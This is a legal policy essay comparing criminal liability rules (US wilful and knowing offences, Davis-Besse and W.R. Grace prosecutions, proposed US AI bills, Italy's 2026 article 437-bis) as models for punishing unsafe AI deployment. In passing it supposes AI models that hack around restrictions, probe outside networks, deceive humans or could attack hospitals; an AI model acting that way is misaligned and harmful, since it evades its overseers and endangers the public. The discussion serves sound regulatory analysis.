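The Supreme Court explained the usual meaning of "wilful" in *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan bought pistols through other people, promised to file off the serial numbers, and sold the pistols on Brooklyn street corners without a dealer's licence. The Court held that prosecutors had to show he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew about the licensing rule. It has required knowledge of the specific legal duty in some other areas, notably tax, where honest people can easily misunderstand their obligations.

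A "knowing" offence usually requires less. In *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1993), two managers of a Honolulu sewage plant had told staff to pump sludge into the ocean, mostly at night. They said they thought their permit allowed it. The appeal court upheld their convictions because they knew what they were discharging, and the offence did not require them to know it was unlawful.

Suppose a law requires AI models to be tested for biological weapons risks before deployment, and a manager deploys one without the test. If the crime is knowing breach, prosecutors need to prove only that she knew nobody had run the test. If it is wilful breach, she has a defence if she honestly misread the law as exempting her model. Rhea has no defence under either standard, since she knew she needed a permit.

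### Executives who did not know

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act goes further by making some executives guilty of breaches they knew nothing about. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled or below strength. A jury convicted him but not the company, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The majority thought people with a responsible share in the business were better placed than the public to guard against the danger.

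The Court applied the same rule to a much larger company in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him, and he left the problem to subordinates. A second inspection found better conditions but still some signs of rodents. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and he was fined $50 on each. Under the *Park* rule, an officer is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the breach and failed to do so. He can argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent it.

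Kuddus, the restaurant director whose manslaughter conviction the Court of Appeal quashed, would probably have been convicted under this rule, because he had the authority to set up an allergy system and did not. Likewise, the chief executive of an AI company could be guilty if her staff skipped a required test without telling her. This would give her a strong reason to check that they were running the tests.

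The rule is tolerable largely because the penalties are light, though they can include prison. In 2016 an appeal court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an Iowa egg company after a salmonella outbreak, although neither had admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated. A long sentence for someone who did not know about the breach would be much harder to defend.

### Davis-Besse

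The best-known nuclear prosecution of this sort concerned the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio. The steel lid of its reactor vessel was more than six inches thick and had 69 nozzles through which operators lowered control rods. The cooling water contained boric acid, which could corrode the lid if the water leaked.

In 2001, engineers at a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles. A cracked nozzle could shoot out of the lid and let coolant escape. On 3 August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, asked plants at high risk to inspect every nozzle by the end of the year or justify waiting. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown in April 2002, because stopping early would be expensive.

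The company sent the NRC a series of letters about its earlier inspections. The appeal judgment, attached to a filing by the NRC (2010), compares the letters with what the engineers had seen. In one letter, the company cited a 1996 inspection as covering all but four nozzles. The engineer in charge had estimated that he could examine only 50 to 60% of the lid, using a camera on a pole. In 2000, acid deposits kept the camera out of five of the 18 access holes. Andrew Siemaszko, who supervised the cleaning that year, first wrote that his team had inspected 95% of the nozzles, changed this to a "majority" when a colleague questioned it, and then settled on 90%. David Geisen, an engineering manager, wrote captions for supposedly representative photographs that showed far less acid than there was.

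The NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid had eaten through the thick steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the coolant. No accident had occurred, and Claims Journal (2008) reported that it was unclear how close the plant had come to one. An official quoted in EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* believed that working safety systems would have averted a disaster, but called the hole "the first step in a series of things that could happen".

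Prosecutors charged Geisen, Siemaszko and a contractor, Rodney Cook, under the general federal law against lying to the government or concealing material facts from it, which carries up to five years in prison. Jurors had to decide whether the statements were false and mattered to the regulator, and whether the men knew they were false. They could do this by comparing letters with videotapes, without estimating the probability of a meltdown.

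Knowledge was still hard to prove. Geisen admitted that his captions were wrong but said he had believed them. The judge told jurors they could also find that he knew the captions were wrong if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2010) defended this instruction, citing evidence that Geisen knew the information was very likely false. His lawyers replied, in a brief published by the defence lawyers' association NACDL, that thousands of mid-level managers who deal with officials every day could face the same charge. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The same rule would make it riskier for a manager at an AI company to sign a safety report after telling her engineers not to show her bad results.

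The jury convicted Geisen on three of five counts in 2007 and acquitted Cook. Geisen received four months of home confinement, three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $7,500 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). A second jury convicted Siemaszko, who also avoided prison and received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine. The NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case* (2009) also describes his temporary ban from the industry.

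The company avoided a trial through an agreement described in the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly lied, paid more than $23 million in fines, and spent $4.3 million on community projects, including a wetland restoration. The NRC fined it another $5.45 million.

The Davis-Besse case shows that prosecutors can punish dangerous conduct without waiting for a disaster, but the financial penalty may have been a weak deterrent. The Justice Department said it reflected the revenue the company had gained by delaying the inspections, and a penalty equal to the gain deters only a company that is sure it will get caught.

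The people who stood trial were also those most directly involved in the paperwork. Siemaszko had earlier tried to keep the reactor shut until the lid was free of deposits, and Geisen had lifted that restriction. Geisen was under pressure from his superiors. His supervisor testified that the consequences of shutting down early would have been "quite severe", and a site vice-president was very upset when the first letter failed. No one more senior than Geisen stood trial. The *Park* rule might have reached more senior managers, but it developed in food and drug law, and the Davis-Besse charges required proof of knowledge.

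### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a similar licensing system for advanced AI, together with an outright ban on the most powerful kind. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It has three main parts:

- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** The bill defines this as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
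- **A ban on systems with warning signs.** Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics. They include an ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- **A pause, followed by licensing.** Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written rules. Companies would then need a federal charter, as Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains.

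Chartered companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary of their plans, Sanders and Casar also promised a "corporate death penalty", which normally means closing a company down.

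The same summary calls 20 years "similar" to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but that crime carries a minimum of 25 years and a maximum of life. The unlicensed reactor offence, which has a maximum of ten years, is a fairer comparison for most AI companies because they are building something both useful and dangerous. The bill also requires less fault, since its criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, while the reactor offence must be wilful.

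The bill's recklessness standard makes it unusually broad when applied to the four cases. The sponsors treat hacking around restrictions as a precursor, so the managers in case 2 could be guilty because they read the engineers' memo and deployed the model anyway. The managers in case 3 could also be guilty. In case 1, the harmless model might still be illegal if it was large enough to need approval and the company did not have that approval.

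The main objection is that the ban may already cover models in everyday use. One precursor it covers is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (Reason, 2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. By the sponsors' own account, leading companies would be in breach as soon as the ban took effect. He also objects to punishing people for what a system could do instead of what it has done. The smallpox ban does the same, but millions of people use AI models for ordinary work. The term "superintelligence" may also be too vague for a criminal statute.

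Some people who share the sponsors' fears also have doubts about the bill. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026)).

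The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. According to Reason, the original bill uses that term only once and never defines it.

### Penalties in current AI law

The main existing AI safety statutes also punish breaches even when no harm results, but mostly with civil or administrative penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would do the same. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) from Ted Lieu's House office.

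| Law | Status | Examples of a breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Not following one's own safety framework, or not reporting a serious incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar failures of safety planning and reporting | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
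| EU AI Act | Fines for general-purpose models possible since August 2026 | Not assessing and reducing a powerful model's serious risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Lacking the ability to shut a model down | $2 million a day |
| Same | Bill | Defying an emergency shutdown order | $20 million a day |

California's law would cover the managers' decision in case 3 if the company's own framework ruled out deploying such a model without safeguards. But the company would pay the penalty, not the managers. The penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company that defied a shutdown order for 30 days could owe $600 million.

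Even that might not deter an executive who believed another month online was worth more. Of all these breaches, defying a shutdown order perhaps most warrants a prison sentence, because the company has received a specific instruction and can hardly plead ignorance. The government could partly fill the gap by also getting a court order, since a person who wilfully defies a court can go to prison for contempt.

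The statute under which Geisen was convicted already applies to AI developers. It covers lies on any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, so it could apply to a company that gives a federal testing body false results, even in a voluntary programme. It is less useful against a company that says nothing, because concealment is generally a crime under the statute only if the law requires disclosure. Nuclear operators have a duty to disclose, and the NRC's rules require the information they submit to be complete and accurate. Federal law places no comparable general duty on AI developers.

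### What a permit crime needs

A permit crime depends on a regulator that can issue permits, set rules and notice when a company breaks them. The NRC has had decades to build such a system, and its regulations identify which breaches can be criminal. For example, eCFR's *Criminal penalties*, a page of the online federal regulations, states that wilful violations of one part of the nuclear rules are crimes and lists the exceptions.

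The rules must also be good enough to justify punishing someone who breaks them without causing harm. Nuclear safety standards have come partly from experience. In the 1990s the NRC thought nozzle cracks posed no imminent threat because operators would notice a leak in time. It changed its mind after the discovery in South Carolina and similar problems in France. AI has fewer settled standards. A rival House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal standards institute publish guidelines for deploying AI agents, but Common Dreams notes that they would be voluntary. The bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would use its testing programme to develop standards and fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by Congress Docket.

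Sanders and Casar would stop advanced development until the new department has written standards. This avoids punishing companies for breaking bad rules, but the length of the pause would depend on how quickly Congress funds the department and officials agree on what is safe. Until then, no developer could get a permit, however careful it was.

Inspection may be the hardest part. The NRC keeps inspectors at every nuclear plant, yet it relied on the company's letters about Davis-Besse, and the hole was found only when the plant shut down to refuel. The agency's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the company had strongly influenced the decision to let the plant keep running. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, with much more money at stake.

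Some AI rules would be easier to enforce than others. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so officials have a reasonable chance of finding an unlicensed one. A ban on possessing a finished model is much harder to enforce, because the model is a set of files that someone can copy to another country in hours. Rules about precursor traits are harder still, because inspectors would have to run their own tests on models inside the company. Some of those tests would have to be long, since the model in case 2 looked harmless for the first hour.

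## Knowing endangerment in US environmental law and the W.R. Grace trial

In the United States, dumping hazardous waste without a permit is punishable by up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 15 years if the offender knows that the dumping places someone else in imminent danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. This more serious crime, called knowing endangerment, usually requires that the offender broke a safety rule and knew of the danger. Prosecutors have used it since the 1980s.

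### Three versions of the offence

Congress has put the offence of knowing endangerment into three environmental laws. The U.S. Code's *Federal enforcement* contains the hazardous waste version, and PolicyRisk's *Enforcement* reproduces the water pollution version. The Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Criminal Provisions Water Pollution*, lists the lower penalties for ordinary water offences.

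| Law | Prohibited act | Maximum without endangerment | Maximum with endangerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Conservation and Recovery Act | Handling hazardous waste in breach of the Act | 2 years, or 5 for breaches such as disposal without a permit | 15 years |
| Clean Water Act | Discharging pollutants without a permit or in breach of one | 3 years if knowing | 15 years |
| Clean Air Act | Releasing a listed hazardous air pollutant | None for the release alone; 5 years for knowingly breaking an emission standard | 15 years |

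The Clean Air Act is the exception, because a company can commit the offence without breaking any other rule, by releasing the pollutant while knowing about the danger. However, the Act exempts releases that comply with an emission standard or a permit. It also has a lesser crime of negligent endangerment, with a maximum of one year in prison, for people who should have noticed the danger but did not.

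The waste offence dates from 1980, when the maximum prison sentence was two years, or five if the defendant had shown extreme indifference to human life. In 1984 Congress raised the maximum to 15 years and stopped requiring proof of any such attitude. At sentencing, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2007 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2007) give judges the same starting point whether or not anyone was hurt, but say a higher sentence may be justified if someone died or was seriously injured.

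### What the defendant must know

Under the waste law, a person knows of the danger if he believes that his conduct is "substantially certain" to put someone at risk of death or serious injury. He does not have to believe that the injury itself is substantially certain. For example, someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger is certain that he is endangering her, although she will probably live.

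Under all three laws, an individual can be convicted only on the basis of their own awareness or belief, not what their colleagues knew. Kuddus, the restaurant director who never saw the allergy note, would therefore not be convicted under this rule. As in David Geisen's trial over Davis-Besse, jurors may consider whether the defendant deliberately avoided information, but they must still be convinced that the defendant actually knew of the danger.

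Defendants can also argue that the victim consented to a foreseeable hazard of a job, or of medical or scientific work. This defence would rarely help an AI developer, because victims such as patients in a hospital hit by a cyberattack would not have consented to that hazard.

### What makes a danger imminent

Courts have read "imminent" more loosely than its ordinary sense of "about to happen". The Tenth Circuit reviewed the first conviction under the waste offence in *United States of America v. Protex Industries, Inc* (1989), a federal appeal by a Colorado company that cleaned and repainted used drums. Many of the drums had held toxic chemicals, and the workers had very little protection. Government experts testified that two workers had solvent poisoning, which had affected their personalities and might have permanently damaged their memory and concentration. A third had no symptoms when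 the expert examined him, but all three had a permanently higher risk of cancer.

The trial judge told jurors that a danger is imminent if conditions "could reasonably be expected" to cause death or serious injury unless someone fixes them. Protex argued that this made the crime unconstitutionally vague, since the statute refers to substantial certainty. The appeal judges replied that substantial certainty describes what the defendant must know, not how likely the injury must be. A company that understood a ban on exposing workers to near-certain danger could also understand one that covered conditions reasonably expected to kill or injure them.

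The judges also rejected Protex's claim that the illness was not serious enough, because the statutory definition of serious injury includes lasting damage to a mental faculty. They relied on the workers' mental symptoms, so there is some doubt about whether an increased risk of cancer alone would be enough.

Protex also complained that inspectors had taken soil samples in 1984 and 1985 and never sent it the results, although the law required them to. The court held that this was no defence, because the company had its own duty to comply. A court would probably also reject this defence from an AI developer if a government testing body found a danger in the developer's model and did not share the results.

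### The bleach plant

The Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Christian A. Hansen* (2001) concerned a factory in Brunswick, Georgia, that used mercury to make bleach and caustic soda. Its parent company went bankrupt in 1991, and money for repairs ran short. Wastewater collected on the floor, and employees had to wade through it to fix the pumps. Some were burned, and tests found mercury in workers' urine at two to five times the acceptable level.

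A jury convicted three men of knowing endangerment and other environmental crimes. Christian Hansen, the founder, received nine years in prison. His son Randall, who had taken over as chief executive, received 46 months, and Alfred Taylor, who had managed the plant for part of 1993, received six and a half years.

The evidence of knowledge was strong. Federal health researchers had told Taylor in 1988 that workers' mercury levels were "extremely high". Randall received daily reports about the plant, and a union representative had complained to all three men. The defence of consent failed because a sister plant in North Carolina lacked these conditions, and because the Brunswick managers had suspended nine workers who refused to repair a pump under the flooded building.

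Taylor was convicted even though he had told Randall about severe safety problems and later recommended closing all or half of the plant. Randall answered, "They won't let me do it," and Taylor stayed on. The appeal court treated one of Taylor's memos as evidence that he knew of the danger. The engineers in case 2 could be in a similar position if they wrote their memo about the model and then helped to launch it. This risk gives engineers a reason to refuse to help with a launch, but also a reason to put fewer of their concerns in writing.

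Randall argued at sentencing that closing the plant would have done greater harm, partly because about 300 people worked there. The trial judge sympathised with the employees but did not accept that financial reasons justified exposing them and the community to an unsafe factory. A chief executive who deployed a dangerous model to keep up with a competitor would have an even weaker excuse.

### The cyanide tank

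In August 1996 Allen Elias, who owned a fertiliser company in Idaho, sent workers into a large storage tank to wash out sludge that he knew contained cyanide. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Allen Elias* (2001), they went in wearing ordinary work clothes and came out with sore throats. The next morning he promised to get safety equipment but told them to carry on without it. About 45 minutes after going back in, one of the workers, Scott Dominguez, collapsed and nearly died. Elias told the fire chief and the doctor treating Dominguez that he knew of no cyanide there.

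Elias received 17 years in prison for endangerment and three other offences. The appeal court accepted that prosecutors did not have to show he meant to harm anyone. But it cancelled an order to pay Dominguez $6.3 million because Congress had not authorised compensation orders for this crime. Legislators writing an AI offence would need to authorise them.

Elias also argued that he could not have known his sludge was legally hazardous. The regulation covered cyanide waste that could give off toxic gas "in a quantity sufficient to present a danger to human health", without setting a figure. The EPA had published an interim laboratory test with a numerical limit, and Elias said his sludge would have passed it easily. The judges held that the cyanide and the workers' earlier complaints would have alerted a reasonable person in the industry to the danger. They added that although the test identified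 some waste as definitely hazardous, waste that passed it was not necessarily safe.

The managers in case 2 might make the same argument as Elias, since their model passed every required test. His case suggests that a court could reject that argument if the managers had other evidence of danger. But people in his industry already knew the dangers of cyanide, whereas the managers could say that nobody was sure how to interpret a model's attempts to find ways into outside networks.

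### Asbestos in Libby

The biggest knowing endangerment case ended in acquittal. From 1963 to 1990 the chemical company W.R. Grace ran a vermiculite mine near Libby, a Montana town of about 2,600 people. Vermiculite is a mineral used in insulation, and the mine's vermiculite contained asbestos. Breathing asbestos can scar the lungs and cause cancer, often decades later. By the time of the trial, people blamed the mine's products for about 2,000 illnesses and 225 deaths, according to Business Insurance's *WR Grace, ex execs acquitted in asbestos trial*.

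In February 2005 a grand jury indicted W.R. Grace and seven former executives and managers. According to a 2008 Justice Department brief, the charges included three counts of endangerment under the Clean Air Act and an alleged conspiracy, from about 1976 to 2002, to endanger people and defraud the government. Courthouse News reported that prosecutors argued executives had known since the 1970s that the vermiculite was poisoning workers and residents. The defence said Grace had spent years cleaning up a plant that was already badly contaminated when the company bought it.

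The endangerment offence in the Clean Air Act took effect in 1990, the year the mine closed, according to The New York Times' *Chemical Company Is Acquitted in Asbestos Case* (2009). The Constitution bars convictions for conduct that was legal at the time, so most of what the executives had done while the mine was open could only be used as background evidence.

The prosecution was also late. Federal prosecutors normally have five years to bring charges, and this conspiracy charge required at least one act within that time that helped carry out the conspiracy. In June 2006 Judge Donald Molloy dismissed the endangerment part of the charge because the indictment did not allege such an act (JURIST's *Federal judge dismisses criminal charge against WR Grace in asbestos case* (2006)). He thought the recent acts looked more like the aftermath of a finished operation. Prosecutors obtained a revised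 indictment within three weeks, but he ruled that it had come too late.

Two months later Molloy made another ruling that could have defeated the prosecution. He adopted the definition of asbestos in an EPA regulation on commercial asbestos, which listed only certain minerals, and excluded test results that did not separate those minerals from others. One study had found that the asbestos at Libby was roughly 84% winchite, 11% richterite and 6% tremolite, and only tremolite was on the list.

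In September 2007, a year after the original trial date, an appeals court reversed both decisions. It held that the Clean Air Act used the ordinary, broader meaning of asbestos, and that the defendants were knowledgeable enough not to need a list of minerals to warn them.

### The trial

The trial took place in early 2009 and lasted almost 11 weeks. Molloy excluded all but seven of 53 prosecution exhibits, according to the Flathead Beacon, a Montana newspaper. Most were company documents more than 20 years old, and he thought they had little to do with a crime created in 1990. The New York Times reported that the jury never saw memos in which executives discussed the cost of people dying in Libby.

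The prosecution's star witness, former Grace executive Robert Locke, had a close relationship with prosecutors and investigators. Molloy called the government's failure to disclose this to the defence in time an "inexcusable dereliction of duty" and told jurors to view Locke's testimony with "great skepticism" (ABA Journal, *Jury Acquits W.R. Grace and Former Execs in Landmark Criminal Asbestos Case*). He refused to dismiss the whole case but wrote that poor planning and incompetence had affected it from the beginning (Los Angeles Times, *Firm acquitted in asbestos case*).

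Prosecutors dropped the charges against two executives during the trial. On 8 May, after deliberating for less than two days, the jury acquitted the company and the other three executives on trial. The American Lawyer's *Big Suits* (2009) noted that people had called the case the biggest criminal environmental prosecution in American history.

### Which problems would recur

The disclosure failures were the prosecutors' own fault, and we can learn little about endangerment law from them. The offence's start date was mostly bad luck. An AI offence could run into the same problem if a developer had published a dangerous model's files before the offence took effect, since the model might keep spreading without any further act by the developer. But a company that runs the model on its own computers decides each day to keep it available, so prosecutors could charge it for what it did after the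 law changed.

Slow-acting harm is a more general problem. Asbestos disease takes so long to appear that, by the time the public learned what had happened in Libby, many of the relevant documents were decades old. An endangerment offence in principle lets prosecutors act before anyone falls ill, but they still have to learn about the danger from someone. If an AI system behaved well for six years before turning dangerous, a five-year time limit on prosecution could expire first, unless the legislature made the limit run from when the company stopped using the system or when the danger came to light.

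Contested science would cause at least as much trouble in AI prosecutions. In *Hansen* and *Elias*, experts could describe what mercury, caustic soda and cyanide do to the body. But in the Grace case, the lawyers spent more than a year arguing over which minerals counted as asbestos. Lawyers in an AI case would probably argue over what counts as a dangerous capability, with much less research to rely on.

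Andrew King-Reis, a law professor quoted in Legal Newsline's *The Libby verdict did the judge play favorites*, said the government's theory in the Grace case was a novel use of the Clean Air Act, so the judge had to make many decisions without guidance. The first judge to try an AI endangerment case would have the same difficulty.

### An AI version

Congress could copy the waste law and make it a crime to deploy a model in breach of a safety rule, knowing that this placed people in imminent danger. Under such a law, the developer in case 1 would be guilty only of the lesser offence of skipping the test, and the managers in case 2 would be guilty of nothing because they broke no rule. A law copied from the Clean Air Act would not require a breach, but its exemption for companies that comply with official standards might still protect the managers. Congress could withhold the exemption from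 developers that know of a danger the official tests do not measure.

The managers in case 3 are better candidates if a statute sets the danger threshold. They could still argue, as they might against a manslaughter charge, that nobody expected the model to attack. Unlike cyanide, which poisons whoever breathes it, a model's ability to attack hospitals hurts people only if the model uses that ability, either on its own or at a person's direction. Prosecutors would therefore need evidence of how the model was likely to behave or how people were likely to use it.

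The word "imminent" would exclude some of the worst risks. If a chief executive sees a 1% chance that her model will kill a million people, it is hard to say that deaths "could reasonably be expected", because the *Protex* definition depends on the likelihood of harm, not its size. To cover such risks, an AI statute would have to define danger to include a small chance of mass death.

The wording of the underlying breach also matters. In *United States v. Borowski* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992), an appeal court held that the Clean Water Act offence did not cover danger to employees handling the pollutants. The danger has to come from the violation itself, in that case the discharge into the sewer. Similarly, a developer might argue that skipping a test endangers nobody because any danger comes from the model. Legislators could avoid this argument by banning deployment without the test,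 instead of just requiring the test.

A Senate committee wrote in 1979 that the waste offence was for "the occasional case" in which it was "merely fortuitous" that the defendant's conduct "may not have caused a disaster". This closely matches case 3. But in *Protex*, *Hansen* and *Elias*, workers had already been poisoned or burned. The law did not require these injuries, but they made the danger much easier to prove.

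Prosecutors have rarely charged knowing endangerment, and usually alongside simpler crimes. It accounted for three of the 19 counts against Protex, one of the 42 in the *Hansen* indictment and one of the four against Elias. If the jury in any of these cases had doubted that the danger was imminent, it could still have convicted the defendants of breaking the waste rules. In the Grace case, the EPA's asbestos emission standards did not apply to the mine, so prosecutors could not charge the defendants with breaching them. If an AI endangerment offence were created without any licensing or testing rules, prosecutors would likewise have no rule violation to fall back on.

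A long sentence can partly make up for rare prosecutions. In the earlier example, a two-year sentence with a 30% chance of conviction gave an expected sentence of 0.6 years. A 15-year sentence would match that with a 4% chance of conviction, but the chance may be even lower for an offence that prosecutors hardly ever charge.

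## Italy's 2026 crime of endangering people with unsafe AI

Since 30 September 2026, Italy has had a crime of endangering people with unsafe AI. Article 437-bis of the Penal Code applies to anyone who leaves safety measures out of a "high-risk" AI system and so puts lives in danger, even if the system never harms anyone. The usual maximum is five years in prison, a third of the maximum for knowing endangerment under US environmental law. But Italian prosecutors have less to prove about the defendant's state of mind, because gross negligence can be enough.

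The offence probably does not cover a general-purpose frontier model unless someone has adapted it for a sensitive use, such as helping to run a power grid or triaging emergency patients.

### How the offence became law

Italy's parliament authorised the government to create the offence in a 2025 law on AI. The cabinet discussed a draft on 10 June 2026 and said in a press release that AI could support decisions but not replace human responsibility (Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026). Parliamentary committees took evidence in July, and ministers approved a final version on 4 August. It appeared in the official gazette on 15 September as Legislative Decree 160, which also regulates police use of facial recognition and lawsuits over damage caused by AI, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

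The June draft had one rule for everybody, from the engineers who train a system to the hospital that uses it. Rinaldini (2026) reports in *Intelligenza artificiale* that the August version has a separate rule for professional users who intentionally fail to adopt human oversight. The word "intentionally" suggests that a hospital may avoid prosecution for careless oversight, although a developer can still be prosecuted for carelessness.

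### What prosecutors have to prove

Under the June draft, the offence of leaving out safety measures had four elements:

1. The defendant was involved in designing, training, producing, marketing or professionally using an AI system.
2. The system was high-risk, as the EU's AI Act uses the term.
3. The defendant failed to adopt human oversight, or failed to adopt technical safety measures that were laid down for such systems and could prevent malfunctions or tampering.
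4. The failure created a concrete danger to someone's life or safety, to the public or to the security of the state.

Suppose a company sells hospitals a system that decides which emergency patients doctors should see first. The company might commit the offence by leaving out a check that stops the system when a monitor sends it faulty readings. A hospital might commit it by giving no doctor the power to overrule the system. The government says it chose the five stages in the first element to cover every role in the AI Act, including importers and distributors (report printed with the draft in Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026). The rule on omissions does not cover a person who uses a system privately.

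The fourth element makes this an offence of concrete endangerment. If the hospital buys the system but never switches it on, no patient is in danger, so nobody commits the offence. The danger must also result from the omission. If the system would have ranked patients just as badly with the check installed, leaving it out did not create the danger.

The basic offence requires *dolo*. Lawyers usually translate this as intention, but it also covers someone who foresees a danger and accepts it. Managers who sell a system knowing that it could kill patients could therefore have *dolo* without wanting anyone to die. If prosecutors cannot prove *dolo*, they can rely on gross negligence instead. Someone who never noticed the danger could then be guilty if a competent developer would almost certainly have noticed it.

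### Prison sentences

The table combines NT+ Diritto's account of the published decree with the June draft's rule on gross negligence, which cuts the sentence by a sixth to a third.

| Conduct | Danger to life or safety | Danger to state security |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately omitting safety measures | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Omitting them through gross negligence | 8 months to 4 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months to 6 years 8 months |
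| Altering a high-risk system | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

Accounts of the offence disagree about which sentencing range applies to danger to the public at large. The June draft mentioned this danger under both the one-to-five-year range and the two-to-eight-year range, so judges would have had to decide which applied. The government's report put it in the higher range, as does Rinaldini, writing about the draft. But NT+ Diritto's report on the published decree puts it in the lower range and reserves the higher one for state security. Studio Cataldi's *IA*, another news report on the decree, also mentions only state security as a reason for a longer sentence. Both reports are short and may simplify the law, but the change they describe would remove the draft's overlap.

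If they are right, a developer whose system could kill thousands of strangers would face the same five-year maximum sentence as one whose system endangered a single patient, unless the first system also endangered state security. A cyberattack on many hospitals at once might well do so.

The third row of the table mainly covers outsiders. The government's example of the gap it wanted to close was someone with no lawful control over a system who manipulates it from outside, such as a hacker who changes how the hospital system ranks patients. The government thought it would be illogical to punish the developer's omission but not an active attack, which it considered more serious. That ranking is reasonable for a single hospital, but when a system is used across the country, a developer's missing safeguard could endanger far more people than one hacker could.

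### Sanctions on companies

Companies face fines of 600 to 1,000 "quotas". Italian courts set the value of a quota between €258 and €1,549 according to the company's finances, so the fine can range from about €155,000 to €1.5 million. This is very little for a frontier developer, which the EU can fine at least ten times as much under the AI Act without a criminal trial.

Bans could hurt a company more. A court can suspend or revoke its licences, exclude it from public contracts and subsidies, or stop it advertising. The government left out a ban on carrying on the business, the most severe sanction in Italian corporate law, because it considered that disproportionate.

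A company is liable only if one of its managers or employees commits the offence in its interest or to its advantage. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* lists saving money on safety checks and getting a product to market sooner as examples. Such a benefit would be easy to show for a developer that skipped safeguards because it was in a hurry.

Prosecutors can pursue the company even if they cannot identify the individual who committed the offence. Rinaldini thinks this could be particularly important for AI, since different people, and often different firms, develop, configure and supervise a system. The company can defend itself by showing that it had an effective compliance programme. This makes Italian law a little like Slabe's proposed offence of failing to prevent harm, although Slabe's offence would apply only after the harm occurred.

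Italy still has outcome-based offences for AI. The same decree makes companies liable for a crime introduced in 2025 that covers spreading deepfakes without the consent of the person depicted and requires proof that the person suffered unjust harm. Individuals face one to five years in prison for this crime, the same as for the basic offence of omitting safety measures, but companies face a lower fine for the deepfake crime.

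### Does it cover a frontier model?

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. Rinaldini explains that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or it can have a listed use, such as critical infrastructure, education, recruitment, policing or border control. A system with a listed use can be exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, unless it profiles people.

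A program that sorts job applications is therefore normally high-risk, although it seems unlikely to kill anyone. A general-purpose model that can disable hospital computers may not be high-risk, because its developer did not build it for any of the listed uses. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and breaking those rules does not make a model a high-risk system.

A frontier developer could still fall under article 437-bis if it sold a version of its model for a listed use, such as controlling a water supply. If another company adapted the model for that purpose, the AI Act would normally make that company mainly responsible for the resulting system. Prosecutors might argue that the engineers who trained the original model were also involved in "training" the water system, but it is unclear whether a court would accept this. In its evidence to parliament, *Dlgs di adeguamento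 della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act* (2026), Meta avoided taking a position on whether it supplies high-risk systems at all.

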